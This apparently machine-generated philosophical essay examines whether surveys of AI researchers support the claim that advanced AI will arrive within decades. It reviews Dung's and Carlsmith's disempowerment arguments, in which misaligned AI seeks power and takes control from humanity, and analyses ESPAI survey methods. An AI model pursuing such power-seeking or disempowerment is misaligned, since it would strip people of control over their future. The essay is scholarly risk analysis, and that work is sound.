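# Surveys of AI Researchers as Evidence That Advanced AI Will Arrive Within Decades

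## The arrival premise and the argument from surveys

In surveys of AI researchers, people who publish in the field estimate when machines will match or exceed human workers. The research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ran one series of these surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, more than any earlier survey of its kind.

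Some philosophers argue that AI may permanently take control of the future away from humanity, and that this may happen within the lifetime of people now alive. Several of these philosophers cite AI researchers' survey estimates to support the claim about timing. Whether the estimates are enough to support it depends on what the philosophical argument requires and on how one infers from survey answers when advanced AI will arrive.

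### Where the date enters the argument

A disempowerment argument is an argument that AI will, or may, permanently disempower humanity. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), gives an explicit version with a deadline of 2100. By permanent disempowerment Dung means any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Extinction is one such condition. Another resembles the present position of chimpanzees, which survive on terms that humans set without consulting them. The argument has five premises:

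1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of this by 2100, someone will build such AI by 2100.
3. If someone builds it, at least some AI with this capability will be misaligned, meaning that it will try to do something other than what its designers want.
4. If there is misaligned AI with this capability by 2100, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
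5. If such AI tries, humanity will have permanently lost control of its future by 2100.

Dung supports the second premise by pointing to commercial and military incentives and to the number of actors who would eventually be able to build such systems. Dung bases the third on the difficulty of specifying goals for an AI and making it keep to them, and the fourth on the usefulness of power for almost any goal. The fifth is close to a tautology, because Dung counts an AI as capable of something only when it would succeed if it tried. The premise could fail only if an AI tried before 2100 and succeeded a little after.

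The arrival premise of a disempowerment argument is the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will be feasible, or that someone will build it, by a stated date within decades. Dung's first premise is the feasibility form, that such AI will exist by 2100 if states, companies and individuals put enough effort into building it and too little into stopping it. Together with the second premise, it implies the stronger form, that someone will build it.

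Every premise after the first is a conditional, so the chain does not start without the first. The effect is easiest to see in probabilities, which is how Dung invites readers to take the argument:

P(disempowerment by 2100) ≥ P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) × P(5 | 1 to 4)

Here P(2 | 1) is the probability of the second premise given the first, and so on. The product is a lower bound because humanity could also lose control in some other way, for instance if a malicious group released an AI built for that purpose. A low probability of arrival makes the whole product low, however likely the later steps are.

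Others besides Dung use this premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a six-premise argument with a deadline of 2070. Its first premise is that by then it will be possible and financially feasible to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks conferring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans with a reasonable grasp of what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%, and a year later he raised the second figure to more than 10%. His original numbers imply a joint probability of roughly 8% for the other five premises. Someone who accepted that 8% but gave arrival by 2070 only a 13% chance would end up at 1% for the whole argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also lists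 "Timelines" as a separate precondition.

Carlsmith holds that his main arguments about disempowerment do not need the relevant systems to appear in any particular period. He picked 2070 to remind readers that many of them, or their children, should expect to see the claims come true or fail. Dung's choice of 2100 is a similar compromise. A later year would make the first premise easier to accept and an earlier one would make the conclusion more radical, while 2100 still falls within the expected lifetime of children born today. Without a date, the argument makes a claim only about some unspecified time. The surveys are used to support the further claim that advanced AI will arrive soon.

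### First-order and second-order evidence

Evidence for an arrival premise comes in two kinds. First-order evidence bears directly on AI progress. It includes what current systems can do, how performance improves as developers train larger models on more data, and how fast computing power gets cheaper. Second-order evidence is what informed people believe about that progress, such as the results of a survey of researchers. Dung supports the first premise with first-order evidence and uses the term "first-order evidence" in this sense to mark a difference from Carlsmith.

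Epistemologists use the term more narrowly and mostly speak of "higher-order" evidence. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* traces that label to Thomas Kelly, while Richard Feldman wrote of "second-order" evidence in 2005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the idea with a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realizes that the thin air at her altitude may be impairing her reasoning, and that pilots in this state get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude is evidence about whether she should trust her arithmetic, not about how much fuel is in the tank.

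Unlike the altimeter reading, a researcher's forecast is testimony about AI itself. Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that a reliable person's assertion is, in a perfectly good sense, evidence that what they assert is true. Like the altimeter reading, the forecast can also give someone reason to recheck their own reasoning. A philosopher who extrapolates computing trends to an arrival in 2035, and then learns that most researchers expect a much later date, has some reason to recheck the extrapolation.

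The two kinds of evidence also overlap. Researchers presumably base their estimates partly on the same capabilities and trends that make up the first-order case, so a reader who has already accounted for those trends cannot treat the survey as wholly independent evidence.

The obvious reason for a philosopher to rely on second-order evidence is a lack of training. Judging whether present methods will keep improving takes technical knowledge that most philosophers lack and may not have the time or ability to acquire. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem, which asks how laypeople can make justified judgments about which experts to believe while remaining laypeople. They cannot test the experts against their own opinions, because they have none on the subject or none they trust. Goldman compares them to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether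 an eyewitness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. A reader of a survey can make similar indirect checks by looking at who answered, how the organisers phrased the question, and how earlier forecasts turned out.

Worsnip sets out a stronger case for deference. Experts have background knowledge that makes them better judges of the evidence, and laypeople tend to be overconfident in their own judgment. Below some threshold of competence, laypeople who add their own reading of the data may only make the result worse. His example is an untrained person who tries to work out from raw climate data whether human activity is warming the planet. Even if they happen to get the right answer, their method was a mistake, and the expert consensus may be the only evidence they can responsibly use.

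Two things make the AI case harder than the climate case. The first is the lack of consensus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a wide range of predictions in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. Worsnip describes the philosopher Michael Huemer's advice to suspend judgment in such situations, because a layperson is even less likely than the experts to settle a question they have not settled. On this advice, a philosopher should not hold a confident view about the date, whether early or late. Spreading one's probability over many decades might count as following it, but that falls well short of the agreement that makes deference on climate so compelling.

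The other difficulty is the word "expert". What Worsnip calls the status conception defines experts as the people the public treats as authorities on a subject. The reliability conception defines them as people with a track record of being right about it. Status is easy to observe but doesn't guarantee reliability, which is hard for a layperson to check. ESPAI's organisers selected by something close to status, since they invited researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Expertise is also specific to a domain. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain, more than most people have, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions within it. When much more capable machine learning systems will arrive may well be a different domain from how present ones work.

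### What the survey questions mean

Two ESPAI questions concern general human-level performance. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The other is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people can.

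Under both definitions, respondents should disregard any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and "think feasibility, not adoption". Either milestone could therefore be reached even if firms kept hiring human accountants after machines could do all their work. In this respect, the questions address Dung's first premise, about what humanity is capable of building, and the second premise needs other evidence.

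Only the HLMI question includes an explicit assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Dung similarly concedes that a nuclear war could halt technological progress and make the first premise false, and that readers unsure how likely this is may take the whole argument as conditional on there being no such war.

The combined answers from 2023 give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but don't give the same chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) until 2116. One would expect the two dates to be close together, since HLMI is defined by tasks, FAOL is defined by jobs, and jobs consist of tasks.

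Each of those years is one point on a curve that gives, for every future year, the probability that the milestone has been reached by then. This probability can only stay the same or rise over time. A respondent might say 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The year usually quoted is the one where the curve crosses 50%, so the forecast leaves a 50% chance that the milestone is reached later or never.

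### The argument from surveys

Philosophers who cite these figures seldom spell out the inference. For example, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, write that humans may "soon" share the world with highly capable AI. They give the 2047 date in a footnote and warn that such predictions are hard even for experts. That is reasonable enough for a review article, but getting from the footnote to the claim takes several steps, and someone could accept some of them while rejecting others.

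A survey records the numbers that some people entered in response to particular questions. The argument from surveys infers the arrival premise from these numbers by making five assumptions. The first three are that the numbers reflect what the respondents think, that the respondents are typical of the researchers invited, and that researchers' opinion is a guide to what will happen. For a probability, being a guide means roughly that events given a 50% chance happen about half the time. The other two assumptions are that the milestone in the question is the one the philosophical argument needs, and that the probability given to it is as high as that argument requires. If the argument from surveys fails, the arrival premise may still be true, and first-order evidence may still support it.

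- S1: The event in the survey question is, or implies, the event named in the arrival premise. This fails if machines could do every task or job better and more cheaply than people and still be unable to disempower humanity.
- S2: The answers report a stable opinion and are not a product of the wording. This fails if a change of wording that should make no difference would have moved the date substantially.
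- S3: Those who answered represent the researchers who received the invitation. This fails if researchers with a particular view of AI's future were more inclined than others to take part.
- S4: Researchers' opinion on this question tracks the truth. This fails if knowing how to build AI systems brings little or no skill in predicting when much more capable ones will arrive.
- S5: The resulting probability is high enough for the arrival premise as stated. This fails if the premise says that advanced AI will arrive by a certain date and the survey supports only a modest chance that it will.

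## How philosophers have used the surveys

Philosophers cite surveys of AI researchers for three purposes. Some use a survey as their main evidence that advanced AI will arrive within decades. Others use one to corroborate arguments about the technology itself that they already find persuasive. Still others use one to answer the charge that only people outside the field worry about advanced AI, and for that purpose the exact arrival date hardly matters.

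These purposes depend on the five premises of the argument from surveys in different ways. An author who relies mainly on a survey needs all of S1 to S5 to hold. If the survey only corroborates other evidence, a weakness in one premise lowers the author's confidence but does not affect that other evidence. An author who cites a survey to show that a worry is not fringe needs the answers to be real opinions (S2) and the respondents to resemble the field (S3), but does not need S4, because a worry can be widespread among people who forecast badly.

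### The survey as a starting point

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on AI that far exceeds human ability, the philosopher Nick Bostrom spends a few pages of the first chapter on expert opinion about when advanced AI will arrive. His main figures come from a survey he ran in 2012 and 2013 with another philosopher, Vincent Müller. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that they approached four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They asked each person for the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

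Müller and Bostrom define "high-level machine intelligence" differently from ESPAI. They meant a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", while ESPAI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A date from Bostrom's book and a date from ESPAI therefore refer to different events, and Bostrom's is easier to reach.

Bostrom gives the median answers for each group and for all four combined. The combined medians are 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. People from the AGI conferences strongly influenced the 50% figure. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses and had a median of 2040, while the medians of the other groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Bostrom's table doesn't include the means, which are much later because a few respondents chose very distant years. Müller and Bostrom report a mean of 2081 for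 the 50% point. They also report that 16.5% of respondents ticked "never" for the 90% year, and that they excluded those answers from the averages.

Bostrom warns that the survey samples are small, that selection may have biased them and, above all, that subjective opinions of this kind are unreliable, so he draws only a weak conclusion. He thinks that, without better data or analysis, it may be reasonable to give human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later.

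Bostrom also thinks the survey numbers he reports put too little probability on late dates. In his view, a 10% chance that the milestone is still unmet in 2075, or even 2100, is too low. Katja Grace, who later led ESPAI, posted notes on his book in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), and in the online discussion below them one contributor asked whether Bostrom should trust his own opinion over the pooled judgement of many experts. He has a partial answer, which is that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field. Anyone who doubts the experts' skill should spread their probability more widely than the experts do, including by putting more of it on late dates.

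Another contributor to the same discussion thought that even a biased survey could set an upper limit on the probability of early arrival. People who choose a career in AI are probably more optimistic than most about its progress, so if they give a 10% chance by 2022, the true chance is probably no higher. This is a sensible way to use a survey, but it doesn't support the arrival premise, which needs a lower limit on that probability.

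Bostrom's argument needs a further step because the AI he worries about is superintelligent. The survey's median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the first milestone, and a 75% chance that they would do so within thirty. Multiplying this 75% by the 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2040 gives a lower bound of roughly 38% for superintelligence by 2070. The calculation is crude because it treats medians from two questions as one person's beliefs, but it shows how much the probability can fall when the further step is included. Bostrom thought machines would probably go from the first milestone to superintelligence faster than the respondents expected.

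Toby Ord (2020) relies more heavily on a survey in *The Precipice*. He uses first-order facts to show that deep learning has revived the old ambition of building general intelligence. One of his examples is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and went from novice to grandmaster level in four hours. But he relies on the 2016 round of ESPAI to estimate how likely success is and when it might come. In that survey, more than 300 leading machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance of HLMI, in ESPAI's sense, by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2025.

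Ord tells readers to interpret the survey results with care. He takes them as a measure of what experts find plausible and notes that the experts disagreed a lot. He then adopts the results as the "starting point in assessing the risks". The main text of the passage includes only the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), not those for full automation of labor.

Ord returns to the survey later in the book, when he estimates the risk from AI. He starts from what he calls the overall view of the expert community, that there is about a one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century. He ends with roughly a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the same period. Together, these estimates imply about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. Halving the chance of arrival while keeping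 the one in five would lower the overall risk to one in twenty.

Of the philosophers discussed here, Ord relies most on a survey, since he uses its result as a factor in his estimate. But he uses only 50% for the whole century, and if the researchers' curve reaches 50% in 2061, it must be higher by the 2110s. A reader could therefore discount the survey somewhat and still accept his figure.

### The survey as one data point among several

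Carlsmith cites the same 2016 survey but relies on it much less. He says that he won't spend much time on forecasts and that his views come partly from investigations by the funder Open Philanthropy, then offers "a few quick data points". The first is a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which starts from estimates of the computation a human brain performs, extrapolates trends in machine learning, and estimates more than a 65% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070. The next is from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where in April 2021 the median forecast for the first publicly known AGI was 2038.

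Carlsmith discusses the survey last. He reports that, depending on how the organisers asked the question, the median researcher gave HLMI a more than 30% or more than 50% chance of arriving by 2066, and full automation of labor a 3% or 10% chance. He calls these views "notably inconsistent" and thinks the specific numbers deserve little weight.

His own figure of about 65% by 2070 is close to the output of Cotra's model and far from the survey answers about full automation. Removing the survey from the list would probably not change his figure. He defends it mainly against very low estimates. He considers anything under about 10% "weirdly confident" and argues that the difficulty of forecasting does not justify assuming that the probability is tiny. This argument is about how to handle uncertainty and does not depend on surveys of researchers.

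Bales and colleagues are harder to classify. In the main text they give first-order reasons to expect progress, such as growing competition, improving hardware and algorithms, and the stated aim of some leading companies to build human-level AI. These are reasons to think that AI will get better, but they don't show that it will reach a particular level in a particular decade. All of their evidence that this will happen "soon" is in the footnote with the 2047 date.

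They pair that date with a Metaculus forecast of 2032 for human-level AI, based on over 2,500 predictions, and refer readers to a comparison of several other estimates. The survey therefore corroborates their general case for progress, but their case for the timing rests mainly on the survey and other people's forecasts. The footnote has no date for full automation of labor. This omission has a limited effect on their argument, because they say their arguments aim at plausibility and not at "very high probability or proof", and a modest chance of arrival within a few decades is enough for that.

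### Dung's case without the surveys

Dung's remark that Carlsmith focuses on second-order evidence, such as surveys, is only partly fair. Two of Carlsmith's three data points are collections of opinion, but he discounts one of them, and the third is Cotra's model, which is built on computing trends. Dung relies on Cotra's work too, but builds an argument on her projection of computing power, whereas Carlsmith reports the probability her model produces. For a reader who hasn't examined the model, that probability is close to testimony.

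Before arguing about dates, Dung asks how capable an AI would have to be to disempower humanity. Superintelligence is more than enough. Like Carlsmith, Dung considers systems that surpass humans in some domains that confer power, and thinks many of these would be capable enough. Humans came to dominate other mammals because of superior cognitive abilities, and machines would have the further advantages of processing signals faster, not tiring, and coordinating almost instantly. They are also easy to copy. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so an organisation able to train one such system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies.

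The argument for the date rests on scaling. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting text follows a power law. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the amount of training data or the computing power spent on training reduces the error by about the same proportion, as long as the other two don't hold the model back.

Dung concedes that the scaling laws for text prediction don't predict how other abilities, such as doing science or planning a war, will improve. But Dung gives two reasons to expect those abilities to improve too. Nobody has identified an important ability that fails to improve with scale, and the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2018 and 2023, looks much larger than the step that remained from GPT-4 to human-level reasoning. Dung argues that it would be quite a coincidence if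 progress levelled off just short of the human level.

If scaling is enough, the remaining question is whether developers can scale far enough by 2100. Dung uses Cotra's projection, in which computing gets cheaper while a growing economy spends more on AI. In that projection, the computing power available for training the largest models grows about ten billion times between 2025 and 2100, an average of one doubling about every two and a quarter years.

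Critics of this reasoning say that deep learning lacks some ingredient of intelligence, such as causal models of the world, a body, or the ability to learn from little data. Dung replies that language models already have versions of most of these abilities, so critics must say exactly what is missing and why more scale won't supply it. This reply is weaker than it looks. Nobody has found an ability that resists scaling, but the strength of that evidence depends on which abilities researchers have thought to test. The comparison between GPT-1, GPT-4 and humans also assumes that the distances between them can be measured in the same units.

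Dung calls the argument tentative and offers another in case scaling falls short. Researchers usually date the start of AI research to 1956, and when Dung was writing, 2100 was further away than 1956. He argues that other breakthroughs could come in that time.

The main attraction of Dung's argument is that it doesn't depend on how survey organisers word their questions or on who replies. But it requires readers to judge technical claims about scaling, which turning to experts was meant to avoid. Dung's conclusion is also vaguer than a survey result. Dung argues that one should give "a significant probability" to sufficiently capable AI by 2100, but doesn't estimate the probability for earlier dates such as 2050.

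Better evidence about when advanced AI will arrive would leave other parts of the dispute open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique that cites both Carlsmith and Dung, challenges the claim that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to seek power. A critic of that claim can accept that very capable AI will arrive this century and still reject the conclusion.

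### The reply to the charge of being fringe

Müller and Bostrom conducted the survey behind *Superintelligence* partly to find out how opinion on superintelligent AI was distributed. They observe that some people were concerned about it arriving within a few decades, while others ignored the subject or thought it science fiction.

Müller and Bostrom's sample was poorly suited to showing whether mainstream researchers shared the concern. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from a conference on philosophy and AI and two on AGI, all of which Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The request to participate also included both their names and a notice that the results would appear in Bostrom's book. The most relevant group is the 100 most-cited authors. Only 29 of them replied, but their median date for a 50% chance of advanced AI was 2050, which at least shows that the idea had some support among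 prominent researchers.

Ord quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who called the concern about existential risk "very much a fringe argument" and said that people actually working in AI did not share it. Ord accepts that this would be a good reason for scepticism if it were true, but he points out that Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, then chief scientist at the AI company DeepMind, had both warned of the danger.

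A survey can show how common a view is better than a few eminent names can, since most fields have prominent dissenters. Ord calls the 2016 round of ESPAI perhaps the best window into what researchers really believe. He reports that 70% of respondents agreed with Russell's broad argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous, and that 48% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, against 12% who wanted a lower one. He also reports that half put the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more.

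These answers are about how risky AI is, not when it will arrive. A researcher could think AI very risky and still expect it to be two centuries away. The timing answers play a smaller part in the reply. Ord uses them to show that the expert community doesn't regard AGI as "an impossible dream", and a 50% date of 2080 would show that about as well as 2061.

People who play down the risk from AI can also use the timing answers. Ord notes that they tend to say AI probably won't match human abilities for decades, and that those who urged caution agreed with them at the time. Both groups could have cited the 2061 estimate. They disagreed about whether a threat several decades away deserves attention now, which no forecast can settle.

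This use of survey answers about risk has drawn criticism from within the field. In the 2023 round, half the respondents again put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking in this way promotes the idea of an existential threat.

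His complaint is about wording, but his refusal also raises a problem about who responds. If researchers who dislike the premise of the questions tend to decline, those who remain will look more worried than the field as a whole. One refusal can't show how often this happened. Even a large correction would leave the reply to Etzioni mostly intact. If a quarter of researchers, rather than half, saw at least a 5% risk, that would be a minority view but hardly a fringe one. An estimate such as Ord's has no such margin for error, because any error in the arrival figure carries over in full to the result.

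### Which date gets quoted

The choice between the two ESPAI milestones, HLMI and full automation of labor, matters most to authors who want a date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked which one other authors had used, looking at the 20 works on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of citations to the 2023 survey's preprint. Eleven cited the survey without giving any of its numbers, and two gave other results. Of the seven that gave a date or probability for either milestone, six gave HLMI only and one gave both.

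The paper by Bales and colleagues is one of the six. The others include two on the economics of transformative AI, one on law and one on people's willingness to use AI for self-improvement, so the habit isn't limited to philosophers.

Seven works are a very small sample, and the top results of a search engine are not a random selection. If authors who quote a single milestone tossed a coin to choose between the two, all six would choose HLMI less than 2% of the time, so some preference for it is likely. Its strength is unclear, because even if the six were a random draw, the true share of such authors who choose HLMI could be as low as about 60%.

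Adamczewski suspects that publishing two separate dates makes it easier for readers to choose the one that fits what they already believe, and recommends combining the answers into a single estimate. Readers could also have more innocent reasons for their choice. For example, more respondents answered the question about tasks, and Carlsmith says that if he had to make his own threshold for dangerous AI more precise, he would choose one close to the HLMI definition.

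Readers who see only the 2047 date don't learn that the date for full automation is 2116. The dates differ largely because people respond differently to "tasks" and "occupations". For an argument with a deadline of 2100, like Dung's, 2047 falls before the deadline and 2116 falls after it.

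## What the surveys asked and how their headline dates are computed

Survey organisers calculate a headline year such as 2047 by asking each respondent for three numbers, turning those numbers into a curve, and combining everyone's curves into one. None of the 2023 ESPAI respondents saw the combined curve, and the organisers didn't ask them about 2047 in particular. The year depends on whom the organisers approached, which milestone they described, and what decisions they made after collecting the answers.

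### The surveys up to 2023

Computer scientists have polled one another about human-level AI since the early 1970s. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted 19 such surveys. The early ones were small and hard to compare, partly because they offered different kinds of answers. For example, in a 2006 conference poll reprinted by Müller and Bostrom, 123 participants chose from a list of periods in which machines might first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

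Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people in late 2012 and the first half of 2013. Their questionnaire let people pick any year up to 5000, or tick "never", for each of the three probabilities.

| Group | Approached | Responded | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
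| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The groups nearly agreed on the 10% date but differed by up to 28 years on the 90% date. Individuals differed far more than groups, which a table of medians doesn't show. The standard deviation of the answers for the 50% date was 153 years.

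*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round of ESPAI. In May and June 2016 the organisers wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey used a deliberately more demanding version of Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence. The 2022 round went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, and 738 took part. For 2023 the organisers added four more publication venues and offered participants $50 each. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues gave much the same answers as those from the original two, so the wider invitation probably had little effect on the dates.

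| Round | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Answers on HLMI / FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 259 / 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 461 / 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 1,714 / 774 |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller than the numbers of participants because the organisers asked each person only a random selection of the questions. The dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) are therefore based on fewer than half as many answers as the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the 2016 FAOL dates are based on fewer than a hundred.

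The published versions of these dates differ slightly. The first announcement of the 2022 round, *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022), gives 2059 for HLMI, while the later paper gives 2060. The later paper also gives two dates for full automation from the 2016 survey, 2136 in its text and 2138 in a table. The 2138 date matches the 122 years in the original report.

The 50% dates for both milestones were earlier in 2023 than in 2016, but the 10% dates were slightly later. Researchers as a group therefore became more confident that the milestones would come this century or soon after it, but not that they would come very soon. Nearly all the change in the 50% date for HLMI happened between 2022 and 2023.

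Zhang and colleagues ran their survey between the first two rounds of ESPAI, mostly in the autumn of 2019. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, received 524 responses and used 296 of them for the forecasts. Their milestone, "human-level machine intelligence", has the same initials as ESPAI's but is easier to reach, because it requires machines to be collectively able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060.

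The date from Zhang and colleagues' survey is within a year of those from ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 surveys, although ESPAI's definition requires machines to do every task, and at lower cost. Researchers may expect machines to master the last tenth of tasks soon after the rest. Or they may be responding to the general idea of human-level AI and paying little attention to the definition, which would make their answers less useful for forecasting one specific event. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions against direct comparison because Zhang and colleagues reworded so many questions.

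Zhang and colleagues also asked the 2016 respondents the original HLMI question again, and could match 49 pairs of answers. The combined 50% date for this group moved from 2062 to 2076 over the three years between surveys, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

### Surveys since 2023

ESPAI has had a fourth round, but its results are hard to find. Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods that she had led another round in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". In May 2026, that FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still takes its main survey date from the 2023 round. It also mixes up two milestones, giving ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI but defining HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's less demanding words.

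An old survey can also be mistaken for a new one. Müller and Bostrom reposted their paper as a preprint in August 2025, so a search for recent work may turn up their 2040 date, which comes from a survey done in 2012 and 2013.

Other surveys of AI researchers have appeared since 2023, but their published findings are mostly about attitudes or methods. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports on a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't show when they expected AGI to arrive, since someone who doubts scaling might still expect a better method within ten years. It bears more directly on Dung's first-order argument, which relies on scaling, though the answers are now more than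 a year and a half old.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London ran a larger survey, with 4,260 respondents, to find out whether the public debate about AI represents researchers' opinions (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They designed it to study attitudes rather than to estimate when AI will reach a milestone. In the most recent survey, which Sandle (2026) covered in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That preference may reflect a belief that powerful AI is close, but a researcher could also hold it because of present harms.

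The interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) largely agreed on the order of events, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole research cycles on its own. They disagreed widely about when an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, might follow.

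Two newer exercises do produce dates, but neither is a survey of AI researchers in the way ESPAI is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel in April and May 2026. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, and it also has a group of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The institute counts an AI system as AGI if it meets three conditions:

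- it is commercially available
- it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks
- it costs no more than five times as much as human labor

The panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen. The median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

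This 2050 is not directly comparable with ESPAI's 2047, because the panel's date leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't come before 2100. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 to include that chance gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the 50% date falls between 2050 and 2065. The conversion is rough, because the medians of two questions need not describe any single panelist. Still, it suggests that a mixed group of experts in 2026 was no more confident of early arrival than the AI researchers of 2023, even though the panel's milestone excludes physical work.

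The other exercise is an open forecasting contest for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the participants' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. People chose whether to take part, and the organisers note that the group had "fairly aggressive timelines". The result describes people with a keen interest in AI forecasting and doesn't represent the opinion of the field, for which 2047 and 2116 are still the figures to examine.

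### From three numbers to a curve

In each round of ESPAI, the organisers randomly split the respondents in half. One half received the fixed-probabilities wording and gave the number of years until the milestone was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half received the fixed-years wording and gave the probability that the milestone would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure was 40 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) attributes this to a typo, and the organisers kept the figure so that later rounds would match.) Each respondent therefore supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Fixed-years answers imply later dates than fixed-probabilities answers, but the calculation treats both kinds alike.

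The organisers then removed answers that were incomplete or made no sense. In 2023, for example, they discarded 555 answers that gave lower probabilities for later years than for earlier ones.

Three points are not yet a curve. To get a probability for every year, the organisers fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. This is a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%:

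F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here t is the number of years since the survey and F(t) is the probability that the milestone has been reached by then. The shape k controls how the curve bends, the scale θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it end at 100%. If a respondent gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitted curve is the one whose k and θ make this sum as small as possible:

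(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

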